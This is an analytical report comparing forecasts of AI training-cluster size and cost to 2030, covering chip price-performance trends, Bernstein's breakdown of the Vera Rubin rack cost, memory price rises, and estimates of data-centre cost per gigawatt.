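OpenAI's spending has run a little ahead of the forecast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. That implies about $17 billion for 2025. Dean forecast $16 billion for 2025 and $40 billion for 2026. The compute shares in his forecast imply that the leading company had 1.6 million H100e around the end of 2025, close to the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. World spending is further ahead of the forecast, reaching nearly $1 trillion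 in 2026, a year earlier than Dean expected.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that compute growth was mostly on pace, but the largest training run may have lagged. The group's best guess was that nobody had yet done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though it stresses that its uncertainty is extremely wide because companies say so little about training. If the guess is right, the chips arrived on schedule and companies used them for more runs, experiments and customers, so Dean's world totals are better supported than his training-run table.

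Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, says the AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that AI computing worldwide would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030, and that the group's forthcoming work has lower growth. Europe 2031 also projects slower growth, reaching about 370 gigawatts by 2031. It expects yearly growth to fall from about 2.2 times to 1.25 times, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Dean had already warned that wafer production would slow the growth of chip output after 2027, so extending his numbers to 2030 requires accounting for that slowdown.

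In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. They present it as a recommendation rather than a prediction, so its path for computing power doesn't replace the 2025 forecast. Without the delay, they say, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, about two years later than in *AI 2027*. Even with slower growth, the clusters of 2030 would probably cost more than OpenBrain's in 2027.

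### The supercomputer trend

Pilz and colleagues built their dataset mostly from public web pages. They ran automated Google searches over successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract the names and chip counts of possible systems, and then checked the candidates by hand. After removing duplicates, planned systems and doubtful entries, they had 389 systems that began operating in 2019 or later. They fitted their trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

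The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5 times a year, with more chips and better chips each contributing about half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Hardware costs grew 1.9 times a year, so performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, a little slower than Dean's rate.

Pilz and colleagues use the owner's reported hardware cost where there is one. Otherwise, they use their chip-counting formula with the latest chip price known before the system opened. They apply the formula's server factor of 1.64, an average from three older Nvidia generations, to every system. Google doesn't sell its chips, so they infer a price from comparable Nvidia products.

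The 15% discount is the least certain of these inputs. Pilz and colleagues chose it partly because it brought their estimates closest to owners' reported costs, but most of those reports come from government laboratories, which negotiate unusually low prices. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, apparently got close to half off the chips for its Summit supercomputer. The researchers think a flat 15% is probably too small for national laboratories and the biggest corporate buyers, and too large for some others.

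The Colossus estimate uses $35,000 per chip, which comes to about $20,400 for the chip itself once the server, network and discount factors are removed. Epoch AI's later data gives a price of $28,000 for an H100 in 2024, and with that price the same formula puts the cost of Colossus at $9.6 billion. That total is well within the stated margin of a factor of three, but using the higher chip price would raise every later year of the projection by more than a third.

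Missing systems are a bigger problem. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Coverage is 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon and zero for Apple, and the dataset includes less than 4% of Google's chips. In June 2024 the leading system in the data was a Meta cluster with 25,000 chips and a hardware cost of $900 million, but Epoch AI later counted about 100,000 H100e for the leading sites of that time. Colossus, nine months later, cost nearly eight times as much as the Meta cluster, though some of that jump is probably due to systems missing from the data.

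Cost figures for older machines also differ between sources. The paper lists Frontier, the US government system that led in June 2022, at $600 million. Epoch AI's page on the cost trend lists it at $200 million, which is the paper's figure for Summit.

### From Colossus to 2030

The projection starts from Colossus in March 2025 and multiplies its cost by 1.9 each year:

*$7 billion × 1.9⁵ = $173 billion*

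Pilz and colleagues round this to $200 billion. Their table dates the result to June 2030, five and a quarter years after March 2025, and counting the extra quarter gives $203 billion. The same method gives 2 million chips, 20 million H100e and a power requirement of 9 gigawatts. They estimate the data center would cost another $10 billion per gigawatt, or $90 billion, for a total of about $290 billion in 2025 dollars.

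The calculation starts from Colossus, the largest known system, rather than from the fitted trend line, so its level depends heavily on that choice. Starting from Meta's $900 million cluster in June 2024 and applying the same growth rate for six years gives only $42 billion. Colossus is the better starting point, since the Meta cluster probably wasn't the real leader. The growth rate of 1.9 times a year may also be too low for companies. Government machines dominated the early years of the data, and the performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7 times a year, against 1.9 times for public ones. Pilz and colleagues note that using only the industry trends would raise their projections.

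"Trends in AI Supercomputers" treats supplying nine gigawatts to one site as a bigger obstacle than money or chips. Microsoft had already announced $80 billion of AI infrastructure spending for 2025, and 2 million chips would be 1% to 27% of the paper's projected world production in 2030. The paper suggests that companies might respond to the power constraint by training across several campuses. The largest campus could then cost well under $290 billion, even if the largest group of chips training one model cost more.

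In August 2026, the web version of the study still projected $200 billion, 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts. Actual plans had moved ahead of the projection's early years. The extrapolation gives 500,000 H100e for June 2026, while Epoch AI's dataset lists Colossus 2 as reaching 1.4 million H100e that year. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, that is a lead of a little over a year. The dataset also includes a rumoured $200 billion Meta campus with 20 million H100e and a rough completion date of 2030. It seems to match the projection exactly, but Epoch AI marks it as unlikely and estimated its H100e from the reported power capacity and completion date, so only the dollar figure is separate evidence.

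Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the same rate as the performance of the leading clusters in Pilz and colleagues' data. If both rates continue, the largest cluster will keep a roughly constant share of new chips. Dean instead expects the leading company's share of all chips in use to at least triple in three years.

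### The three projections compared

The next table compares the projections on the same basis. Facility costs for Dean and for Pilz and colleagues are calculated at $10 billion per gigawatt, while Aschenbrenner's prices already include buildings and power. His 2026 cost is the version that assumes 35% annual gains from 2024.

| Projection | Date | H100e | Hardware | Hardware per H100e | Total with facility | Total per H100e |
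|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 2026 | 1M | – | – | $27B | $27,000 |
| Dean, Agent-2 | 2026–27 | 1.9M | $38B | $20,000 | $52B | $27,000 |
| Pilz and colleagues | June 2026 | 500,000 | $14B | $28,000 | $20B | $40,000 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2030 | 100M | – | – | $1T | $10,000 |
| Pilz and colleagues | June 2030 | 20M | $200B | $10,000 | $290B | $14,500 |

For 2026, Aschenbrenner and Dean reach the same total per H100e. Pilz and colleagues' figure is higher, mainly because their path starts from Colossus, which consists of H100s and H200s and is therefore one chip generation behind. Before rounding, their trend gives hardware prices of about $27,000 in 2026, $20,000 in 2027 and $15,000 in 2028. Dean's prices are almost the same, but each comes a year earlier.

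Aschenbrenner's total cost for 2030 is 3.4 times that of Pilz and colleagues. His cluster has five times as many H100e, each about 30% cheaper, so his total is larger only because his cluster is larger. At their price per H100e, his cluster would cost $1.45 trillion.

His lower price is also hard to reconcile with his 1 kilowatt per H100e, which is more than twice the 450 watts that the projection by Pilz and colleagues implies. At $10 billion per gigawatt, a 100-gigawatt facility would cost $1 trillion, leaving none of his $1 trillion for hardware. At 450 watts per H100e, the same cluster would need a 45-gigawatt facility costing $450 billion, leaving $5,500 per H100e for hardware. Dean's prices stop in 2027, but if they kept falling at his average rate, with a dollar buying 1.4 times as much computing power each year, they would reach about $5,500 in 2030.

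## Chip and server prices

Aschenbrenner, Dean, and Pilz and colleagues all expect a dollar to buy roughly 30% to 40% more computing power each year. But chips themselves have become more expensive. A rack holding 72 of Nvidia's newest chips costs $7 million to $9 million, about twice as much as the previous generation's rack. The price per H100-equivalent falls only because each new rack's computing power has grown faster than its price. A hardware estimate therefore depends on what buyers actually pay and how much of the advertised computing power a training run can use.

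### What chips have cost

Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2016, the P100, cost $5,700. The H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022, but it did 17 times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). That is an improvement of 60% a year. Some of it came from developers learning to train models with shorter numbers, since halving their length roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar across all chip generations since the early 2010s doubled about every 2.5 years, or grew 32% a year.

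The H100's price is uncertain by about a fifth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates chip sales, instead uses Nvidia's reported revenue and gets $126 billion, or about $30,000 each. Both of Huang's numbers look rounded.

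Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, includes the GB200 and a later upgrade, the GB300. Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for a GB300. Investment banks expect the generation after that, Rubin, to sell for about $55,000 per chip.

### Epoch AI's measurement

In 2026, Epoch AI measured price-performance from the chips that companies actually bought:

*performance per dollar in a quarter = combined peak performance of the chips sold ÷ dollars spent on them*

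The data covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Each chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it, so a very cheap chip that few companies buy barely affects the result. To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit operations.

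Performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. A trend line through the twelve quarters rises 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At the central rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment the rate is 45%, which is better for projecting prices in a future year's dollars.

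Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money went to H100s and their price fell slowly. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, which accounted for 79% of spending by the last quarter of 2025. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

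The growth rate depends on how it is measured, because the data cover few quarters and include one big jump. From the first quarter to the last, the increase is 2.5-fold over two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. The fitted line gives a higher rate because the first quarter lies above it. Companies spent little on AI chips in early 2023, and almost a third of that money went to a group of better-value chips that includes Google's.

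Epoch AI uses peak specifications, but real performance also depends on memory, software and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Peak figures therefore understated progress in running agents, but this is little evidence about training.

The prices are for chips or modules, without the servers around them. By one estimate, an H100 server with eight chips costs 38% more than the chips alone. If this premium stayed constant, it would raise the price of every H100e without changing the growth rate, but it is much larger for Rubin racks.

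Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Epoch AI values these at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would pay more, so this makes the chips look like better value. The effect on the average is small, though. Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 were far better value than any Nvidia chip in the last quarter of 2025, but they accounted for only 5% of spending, and removing them lowers that quarter's average by about 6%. Google's other chips may matter a little more, but the published data groups them with several companies' products.

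Epoch AI also gives every chip except the H100 a single price for its whole life. Its series stops at the end of 2025, before memory became much more expensive in 2026.

### Inside a Vera Rubin rack

Nvidia sells most of its newest chips in racks. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs, which do the training arithmetic, and 36 Vera CPUs, general-purpose processors that feed data to the GPUs. Fast links let the GPUs work almost as one machine.

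In June 2026 analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that one rack costs $9.1 million. 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, sets out the parts. Bernstein cut the estimate to $7.52 million in October, and 财联社's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026) has the new breakdown:

| Part | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs at $55,000 | $3.96M | $3.96M |
| High-bandwidth memory for the GPUs (20.7 TB) | $1.09M | $0.70M |
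| Memory for the CPUs (54 TB) | $0.80M | $0.89M |
| Flash storage | $1.28M | $0.22M |
| Networking | $1.27M | $1.17M |
| Cooling | $0.16M | $0.10M |
| CPUs, power supplies, boards and the rest | $0.54M | $0.48M |
| **Total** | **$9.1M** | **$7.52M** |

The last row of parts is the total minus the other parts. Bernstein lists the GPU's high-bandwidth memory separately, so a Rubin GPU with its memory costs about $65,000 at the October prices.

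These are the prices buyers pay, not Nvidia's own costs, even though analysts call such a list a bill of materials. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* points out that a similar list from the bank Morgan Stanley shows what cloud companies pay.

GPUs make up 53% of the October total. With their memory, they cost $4.66 million, and the rest of the rack adds another 61%. One estimate in Epoch AI's methodology puts the GB200 rack at $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, which is 19% to 32% more than the chip's price of about $37,000. Comparing only chip prices would therefore overstate how well Rubin compares with Blackwell on price.

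Networking costs $1.17 million. About half of this is for links inside the rack, and $0.50 million is for links to other racks, which a training cluster needs but many server prices exclude. Cooling costs twice as much as in a GB200 rack because the new rack draws about 220 kilowatts, but it is still just over 1% of the total.

### What memory did to the estimate

A Rubin rack needs high-bandwidth memory for its GPUs, ordinary memory chips (DRAM) for its CPUs, and flash chips, which store data when the power is off. The same few companies make most of all three, and AI demand has pushed up the price of each.

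According to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), contract prices for DRAM rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, and will likely rise another 20% in the fourth. Together, these increases would triple the price in nine months. Flash prices rose 11-fold between April 2023 and May 2026, according to Bernstein.

Nvidia also put much more memory in each rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* compares the 54 terabytes of CPU memory in a Rubin rack with 17 in a GB200 rack, and cites an estimate that Nvidia paid $8 per gigabyte in early 2026. Bernstein assumed $16.45 in October. The CPU memory would cost $136,000 in a GB200 rack at the lower price and $888,000 in a Rubin rack at the higher one.

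Morgan Stanley estimated the price of a whole Rubin rack at $7.8 million before Bernstein published its June estimate. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, reports that Morgan Stanley expected the cost of memory to rise from $374,000 in a Blackwell rack to $2.0 million, and the cost of GPUs to rise 57% to nearly $4 million. Press accounts differ on whether the $2.0 million includes high-bandwidth memory.

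Bernstein thought the $7.8 million estimate was too low because of "stale memory prices", according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. HBM4, the high-bandwidth memory in Rubin, cost about $16.60 per gigabyte at the time. The analysts expected it to reach $53 in 2027, when Nvidia would be shipping the racks in volume, and expected Nvidia to pass the increase on. For the 20.7 terabytes in a rack, the increase comes to about $750,000, over half of the gap between the two estimates.

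By October, Bernstein had lowered its estimate of the HBM4 price from $48 to $30.60 per gigabyte because suppliers were getting less than it had expected. Nvidia adds about 10% when it resells the memory, which is why the June price was $53 rather than $48. The lower estimate reduces the price of the rack by about $400,000.

Storage accounts for a bigger part of the cut, about $1.06 million of the $1.58 million. In June Bernstein assumed 2.2 petabytes of flash inside the rack and another 1.2 petabytes outside it. In October it assumed 576 terabytes inside and stopped counting the external storage. At the June price, the smaller internal capacity saves about $600,000. Leaving out the external storage saves about $440,000, though a buyer who needs that storage still has to pay for it. Slightly higher DRAM and flash prices added about $90,000. Changes in memory prices therefore explain only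 about $300,000 of the cut, a fifth of the total.

Other evidence suggests that $30.60 per gigabyte is reasonable but a little low. In August the investment bank Cantor heard that the Korean supplier SK hynix was charging Nvidia $32, according to 박 (2026), *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*. The research firm TrendForce forecasts a 2027 average equal to $30.70 across all types of high-bandwidth memory, and $24 to $40 for HBM4, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*. SK hynix said in late October that it had settled its 2027 prices with its main customers, but it did not publish them. If Nvidia pays $40, the rack costs about $210,000 (3%) more.

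TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) also estimates that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. In Bernstein's rack, memory and storage make up only 24% of the price. The two estimates measure different things, because cloud companies also buy ordinary servers and storage systems, which contain a lot of memory and no GPUs. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that Bernstein's memory costs are more likely too low than too high.

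Pressure on memory prices should ease in 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecast DRAM price increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, shrinking to 0% to 5% by the third. A week later, TrendForce forecast flat DRAM contract prices for the second half of the year and falling flash prices, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026).

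That may not make racks cheaper. TrendForce (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia plans to increase server prices by more than 15% in early 2027, which would raise Bernstein's October figure to about $8.6 million. Nvidia may instead put less memory in each rack. TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026) reported in July that it was already doing so.

### Why the same computing power has different prices

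Most of the price of an Nvidia chip is gross profit. The bank UBS estimates that a Rubin GPU costs about $9,250 to make, including its memory, according to cnBeta's *英伟达Kyber机柜显露真容 内存总量飙升至340.4TB 造价或高达4160万美元* (2026). At a selling price of $55,000, Nvidia's gross margin is 83%. At Bernstein's October memory price, the chip would cost about $12,000 to make, and the margin would still be close to 80%.

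Google pays a smaller margin. It designs its TPUs with Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their production and sells them to Google. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's margin at about 60%. The relation between cost and price is

*price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)*

so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin and $5,000 at an 80% margin. Amazon pays even less relative to cost, because it owns the team that designs its Trainium chips.

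The next table shows how this affects the price of an H100e. It covers only chips and their memory, at 8-bit arithmetic. The Rubin price is Bernstein's from October, and the others come from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Price to the buyer | Computing power (H100e) | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 2022–23 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $39,000 |
| Nvidia H100, 2025 | $26,000 | 1 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $15,000 |
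| Nvidia Rubin | $65,000 | 8.9 | $7,300 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 |

Google's advantage is smaller for a complete system, which also needs CPUs, memory and networking. Bernstein prices a TPU v7 system of 64 chips at $2.69 million, or about $18,000 per H100e, and a GB200 rack at $4.13 million, or about $23,000 per H100e. Bernstein prices each TPU at $22,000 before memory, much higher than Epoch AI's $12,000. At Epoch AI's price, the system would cost about $12,000 per H100e.

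Google pays between 20% and 47% less per H100e than a company buying GB200 racks. A Rubin rack, at $7.52 million for about 640 H100e, costs $11,800 per H100e, so one new generation of Nvidia chips is enough to cancel Google's price advantage, at least until Google moves to its next TPU.

A lower margin on the main chip doesn't always make a system much cheaper. Bernstein estimates that AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, charges $35,000 for a GPU without memory, which saves $1.44 million on a rack of 72 compared with Nvidia's GPUs. But AMD's rack has 50% more high-bandwidth memory than Nvidia's, as well as more CPU memory and networking, so it costs only $190,000 less in total.

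Large buyers also get lower prices for the same machines. The bank HSBC estimates that a GB300 rack sells for $3 million, while Apple, which isn't a major buyer of AI hardware, reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack.

### One chip, several speeds

Nvidia's specifications for the Rubin GPU include several speeds, depending on the length of the numbers. NVIDIA lists, in PFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations per second):

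| Arithmetic | Speed of one Rubin GPU |
|---|---|
| 4-bit, for running models, assuming the chip can skip many zeros | 50 |
| 4-bit, for training | 35 |
| 8-bit, for training | 17.5 |
| 16-bit | 4 |

An H100 does about 2 PFLOPS at 8 bits and 1 at 16 bits. A Rubin GPU is equivalent in speed to 8.9 H100s at 8 bits and 4 at 16 bits. Dean expected it to match six H100s at 16 bits.

Whether a Rubin rack provides more computation per dollar than a GB200 rack depends on the number format. A GB200 rack does about 360 PFLOPS at 8 bits and 180 at 16 bits, while a Rubin rack does 1,260 at 8 bits and 288 at 16 bits. At Bernstein's October prices, the Rubin rack costs 1.8 times as much. It therefore provides 1.9 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar, but about 12% less 16-bit arithmetic.

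Bernstein's June estimate lists the Rubin rack at 2,520 PFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic and the Blackwell rack at 720, but Nvidia gives 2,520 as Rubin's 4-bit training speed. The Blackwell figure is also about twice what Epoch AI's data implies, probably because it assumes the chip can skip zeros. The two errors cancel, so the 3.5-fold gain that Bernstein reports is correct for 8-bit training.

Four-bit arithmetic also raises Epoch AI's growth rate. IFP, a think tank, notes that Blackwell chips look substantially more powerful than the H100's generation when compared at 4 bits. The GB300 costs about 16% more than the GB200 but offers 32% more performance per dollar on Epoch AI's measure, so its peak score must be about 50% higher. If the GB300 is no faster than the GB200 at 8 bits, using its 8-bit speed cuts annual growth between the first and last quarters from 40% to 30%.

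Eight-bit arithmetic is the fairest basis of comparison for late 2026. Epoch AI finds that AI developers now commonly use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a very large model with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200, which is close to the 3.5-fold gain at 8 bits, but Nvidia sells the chips and its projection covers only one type of model. Epoch AI also thinks there is little or no room to use even fewer bits.

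### A range for the improvement and the price

Epoch AI's rate leaves out parts of the server, so the prices of complete servers provide a check on it. In 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that a server with eight H100s cost $270,000, or about $34,000 per H100e. If a Rubin rack costs $11,800 per H100e in late 2026, compute per dollar will have improved by 35% a year. With Bernstein's June price for the rack, the improvement is 28% a year.

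Starting from Blackwell gives a lower rate of improvement, about 25% a year over the roughly two years to Rubin. SemiAnalysis put a GB200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, about $18,000 per H100e, when Nvidia was introducing it. Bernstein's $4.13 million for the same rack would give a faster rate, but that estimate dates from October 2026, after memory prices rose.

A range of 25% to 45% a year fits this evidence. The low end comes from the step from Blackwell to Rubin, and the high end is Epoch AI's rate before adjusting for inflation. The middle, 35%, matches the H100-to-Rubin comparison and Aschenbrenner's assumption, and is close to the long-run rate of 32%. Rates near 50% are possible for a few years, as when Blackwell arrived, but they would be hard to sustain until 2030 without further gains from lower-precision number formats.

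Hardware bought in late 2026 costs from about $12,000 per H100e for a Rubin rack, by Bernstein's October estimate, to about $23,000 for a GB200 rack. Nvidia's planned price increase would raise the Rubin figure to at least $13,600. Few buyers are getting only Rubin yet. Bernstein estimates that Rubin makes up 23% of the AI equipment shipped in 2026, measured by power draw.

For a large training cluster finished around the end of the year, $15,000 is a reasonable single figure. It corresponds to a cluster that gets 70% of its computing power from Rubin racks and 30% from GB200 racks, and it matches Dean's price for 2027. The figure includes servers and the network between them, but not the building or its power supply. A developer that still trains with 16-bit numbers would pay about $25,000.

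## The price of a gigawatt

The $15,000 per H100e from the end of 2026 covers servers and the network between them, but not the building, power supply or cooling system. Those costs depend mainly on how much electricity the site uses, so analysts quote them per gigawatt, and many quote the price of the whole cluster that way too. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the whole cluster at about $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. The last row of Aschenbrenner's table implies $10 billion.

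### Why dollars per gigawatt change less than dollars per chip

In October 2026 Bernstein compared five AI systems, and 财联社 lists what each would cost at a site that draws one gigawatt in total. A tilde marks a number that follows from Bernstein's other figures.

| System | Price per system | Power per system | Systems per GW | Cost of systems per GW | Cost of whole site per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
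| Nvidia GB200 rack | $4.13M | ~130 kW | ~5,900 | ~$24B | $36.5B |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | $7.52M | 220 kW | 3,557 | $26.8B | $39.5B |
| Google TPU v7, 64 chips | $2.69M | 80 kW | 9,783 | $26.3B | $39.0B |
| AMD Helios rack | $7.33M | ~250 kW | ~3,100 | ~$23B | $35.7B |
| OpenAI Jalapeño, two racks | $5.03M | ~180 kW | ~4,400 | ~$22B | $34.6B |

A Rubin rack costs 1.8 times as much as a GB200 rack but draws 1.7 times as much power, so a one-gigawatt site holds about 40% fewer racks and costs only 8% more. Google's system costs just over a third as much as a Rubin rack, but one-gigawatt sites built with the two systems cost within $500 million of each other.

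Everything except the racks costs about $12.7 billion in every row but the GB200's, where it costs closer to $12 billion. The $12.7 billion consists of $4.5 billion for land and buildings, $3.2 billion for power equipment, $1.8 billion for cooling, and $3.2 billion for other mechanical and electrical equipment.

The rest of the price is a product:

*hardware cost per gigawatt = computing power per gigawatt × price per unit of computing power*

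New chips do more computation per watt, which raises the cost of a gigawatt, but they also cost less per unit of computation, which lowers it. A gigawatt of Rubin racks does 2.1 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a gigawatt of GB200 racks, and each dollar buys 1.9 times as much, so the hardware costs about 9% more. Over a longer period the two effects nearly cancel. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading clusters improved 1.34-fold a year, and server price-performance improved about 1.35-fold a year between the H100 and Rubin.

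This balance is partly physical, because chips with more silicon and memory cost more to make and use more electricity. It also depends on Nvidia's pricing, which could upset it. In NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, argued that a customer with one gigawatt of power earns revenue in proportion to the computation it gets from each watt. Such a customer would pay extra for an efficient chip, so Nvidia has room to raise the price of a gigawatt with each generation of chips.

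Two sites with similar prices can also have very different amounts of computing power. At 8-bit precision, the GB200 site in the table has about 1.1 million H100e at $34,000 each, buildings included, while the Rubin site has 2.3 million at $17,000 each. The cheapest site in the table uses OpenAI's Jalapeño, but OpenAI designed that chip to run finished models, so the site isn't a guide to the price of a training cluster.

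### IT power and facility power

Bernstein measures a gigawatt as facility power, the power the whole site draws. It assumes that the site draws 1.15 times as much as the computing equipment (the IT power) and that the AI racks account for 90% of IT power, so the racks get 78% of the site's electricity. The same Rubin site therefore costs $39.5 billion per gigawatt of facility power, $45 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $51 billion per gigawatt that reaches the racks.

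Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion is per gigawatt of IT power. At its ratio of 1.3 between facility power and IT power, that is $34 billion per gigawatt of facility power, a little above the rounded $30 billion that it quotes. On that basis, its estimate is slightly lower than the $35 billion that Bernstein published in the same month, November 2025.

Whether a gigawatt means facility power or IT power also affects how much computing a company appears to have announced. A one-gigawatt campus full of Rubin racks has 2.3 million H100e if the gigawatt is facility power and 2.6 million if it is IT power. The ratio of facility power to IT power is also uncertain. With Epoch AI's 1.3 instead of Bernstein's 1.15, the facility-power figure falls to about 2.0 million.

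### What the estimates include

Bernstein has revised its estimate of the cost of a gigawatt twice within a year. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (Investing.com, 2025) describes its November 2025 estimate of $35 billion for a site with GB200 racks. Bernstein estimated that each rack cost $3.4 million, plus $2.5 million for its share of the site. GPUs made up 39% of the total, networking 13%, and mechanical and electrical systems close to a third.

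In June 2026 it priced a Rubin site at $47.3 billion, with $32.3 billion for racks and about $15 billion for the site itself. 卜 reports that the same note put a site with Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation, at about $40.5 billion. By October the estimates were $39.5 billion for Rubin and $36.5 billion for Blackwell. The Blackwell estimate thus rose from $35 billion to $40.5 billion and then fell to $36.5 billion, and both changes were larger than the $3 billion gap between the two generations in October.

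The Rubin figure fell by $7.8 billion, with about $5.5 billion of that from cheaper racks and the rest from a cheaper site. Some of the rack saving comes from leaving out external storage, which would add $1.6 billion per gigawatt at the June price. A buyer who needs that storage would pay about $41 billion.

Foxconn's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt probably comes from Bernstein's June estimate. *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba, 2026) attributes it to Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia's racks. Liu cited 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each and an electricity bill of $1.3 billion a year, and all three numbers had appeared in Bernstein's note eleven days earlier. Bernstein has since lowered its estimate of the rack's price, so there is little reason to keep using $47 billion.

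Nvidia's figure is the highest. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in August 2025, Huang told investors that a one-gigawatt "AI factory" costs $50–60 billion, of which Nvidia's products make up about $35 billion. Bernstein thought his estimate reflected later, more expensive chips. A year later, on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang put the total at $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years before.

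Nvidia's account of its own share has changed too:

| Call | H100 generation | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $20–25B | about $30B | higher |
| August 2026 | $18B | $25B | $40B |

Later figures for older chips are lower, which makes the growth look steeper. The $18 billion is at least plausible, because at 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a gigawatt powers about 714,000 chips, which cost $17.9 billion at $25,000 each.

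The $40 billion is harder to reproduce. Bernstein puts Rubin racks at $26.8 billion per gigawatt, including parts made by other companies. The 15% price increase planned for early 2027 would bring that to about $31 billion. Most of the remaining $9 billion probably comes from products that only some customers would buy. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, called the $40 billion a "revenue opportunity". It covers Nvidia's CPUs, several kinds of networking, and Groq chips that run finished models very quickly, which a training cluster doesn't need.

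Nvidia gains from a high figure per gigawatt, because investors multiply it by the gigawatts that customers announce. Kress said in the same call that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware. That is worth $480 billion to Nvidia at $40 billion per gigawatt and $300 billion at $25 billion. Its rivals Broadcom and AMD have put their own potential revenue at roughly $15–20 billion per gigawatt. A low figure suits companies that sell themselves as the cheaper choice, though it also means less revenue for them. Bernstein recommended Nvidia's shares in June 2026, so it doesn't seem to have a motive for keeping its estimates low.

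Two estimates come from sources that don't sell chips. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment and a third for property and power infrastructure. IT之家 reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, using data from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, expects a gigawatt of capacity in Abilene, Texas, to cost more than $30 billion.

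| Estimate | Date | Hardware | Total per GW | Computing equipment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Aug 2025 | not stated | $50–60B | $35B (Nvidia's part) | $15–25B |
| Epoch AI, IT power | Nov 2025 | typical site | $44B | $30B | $14B |
| Bernstein | Nov 2025 | GB200 | $35B | $20B | $15B |
| Bernstein | June 2026 | Rubin | $47.3B | $32.3B | $15B |
| Nvidia | Aug 2026 | Rubin | $60B | $40B (Nvidia's part) | $20B |
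| Van Nieuwerburgh | Sept 2026 | AI campus | $41B | $27B | $14B |
| Bernstein | Oct 2026 | Rubin | $39.5B | $26.8B | $12.7B |

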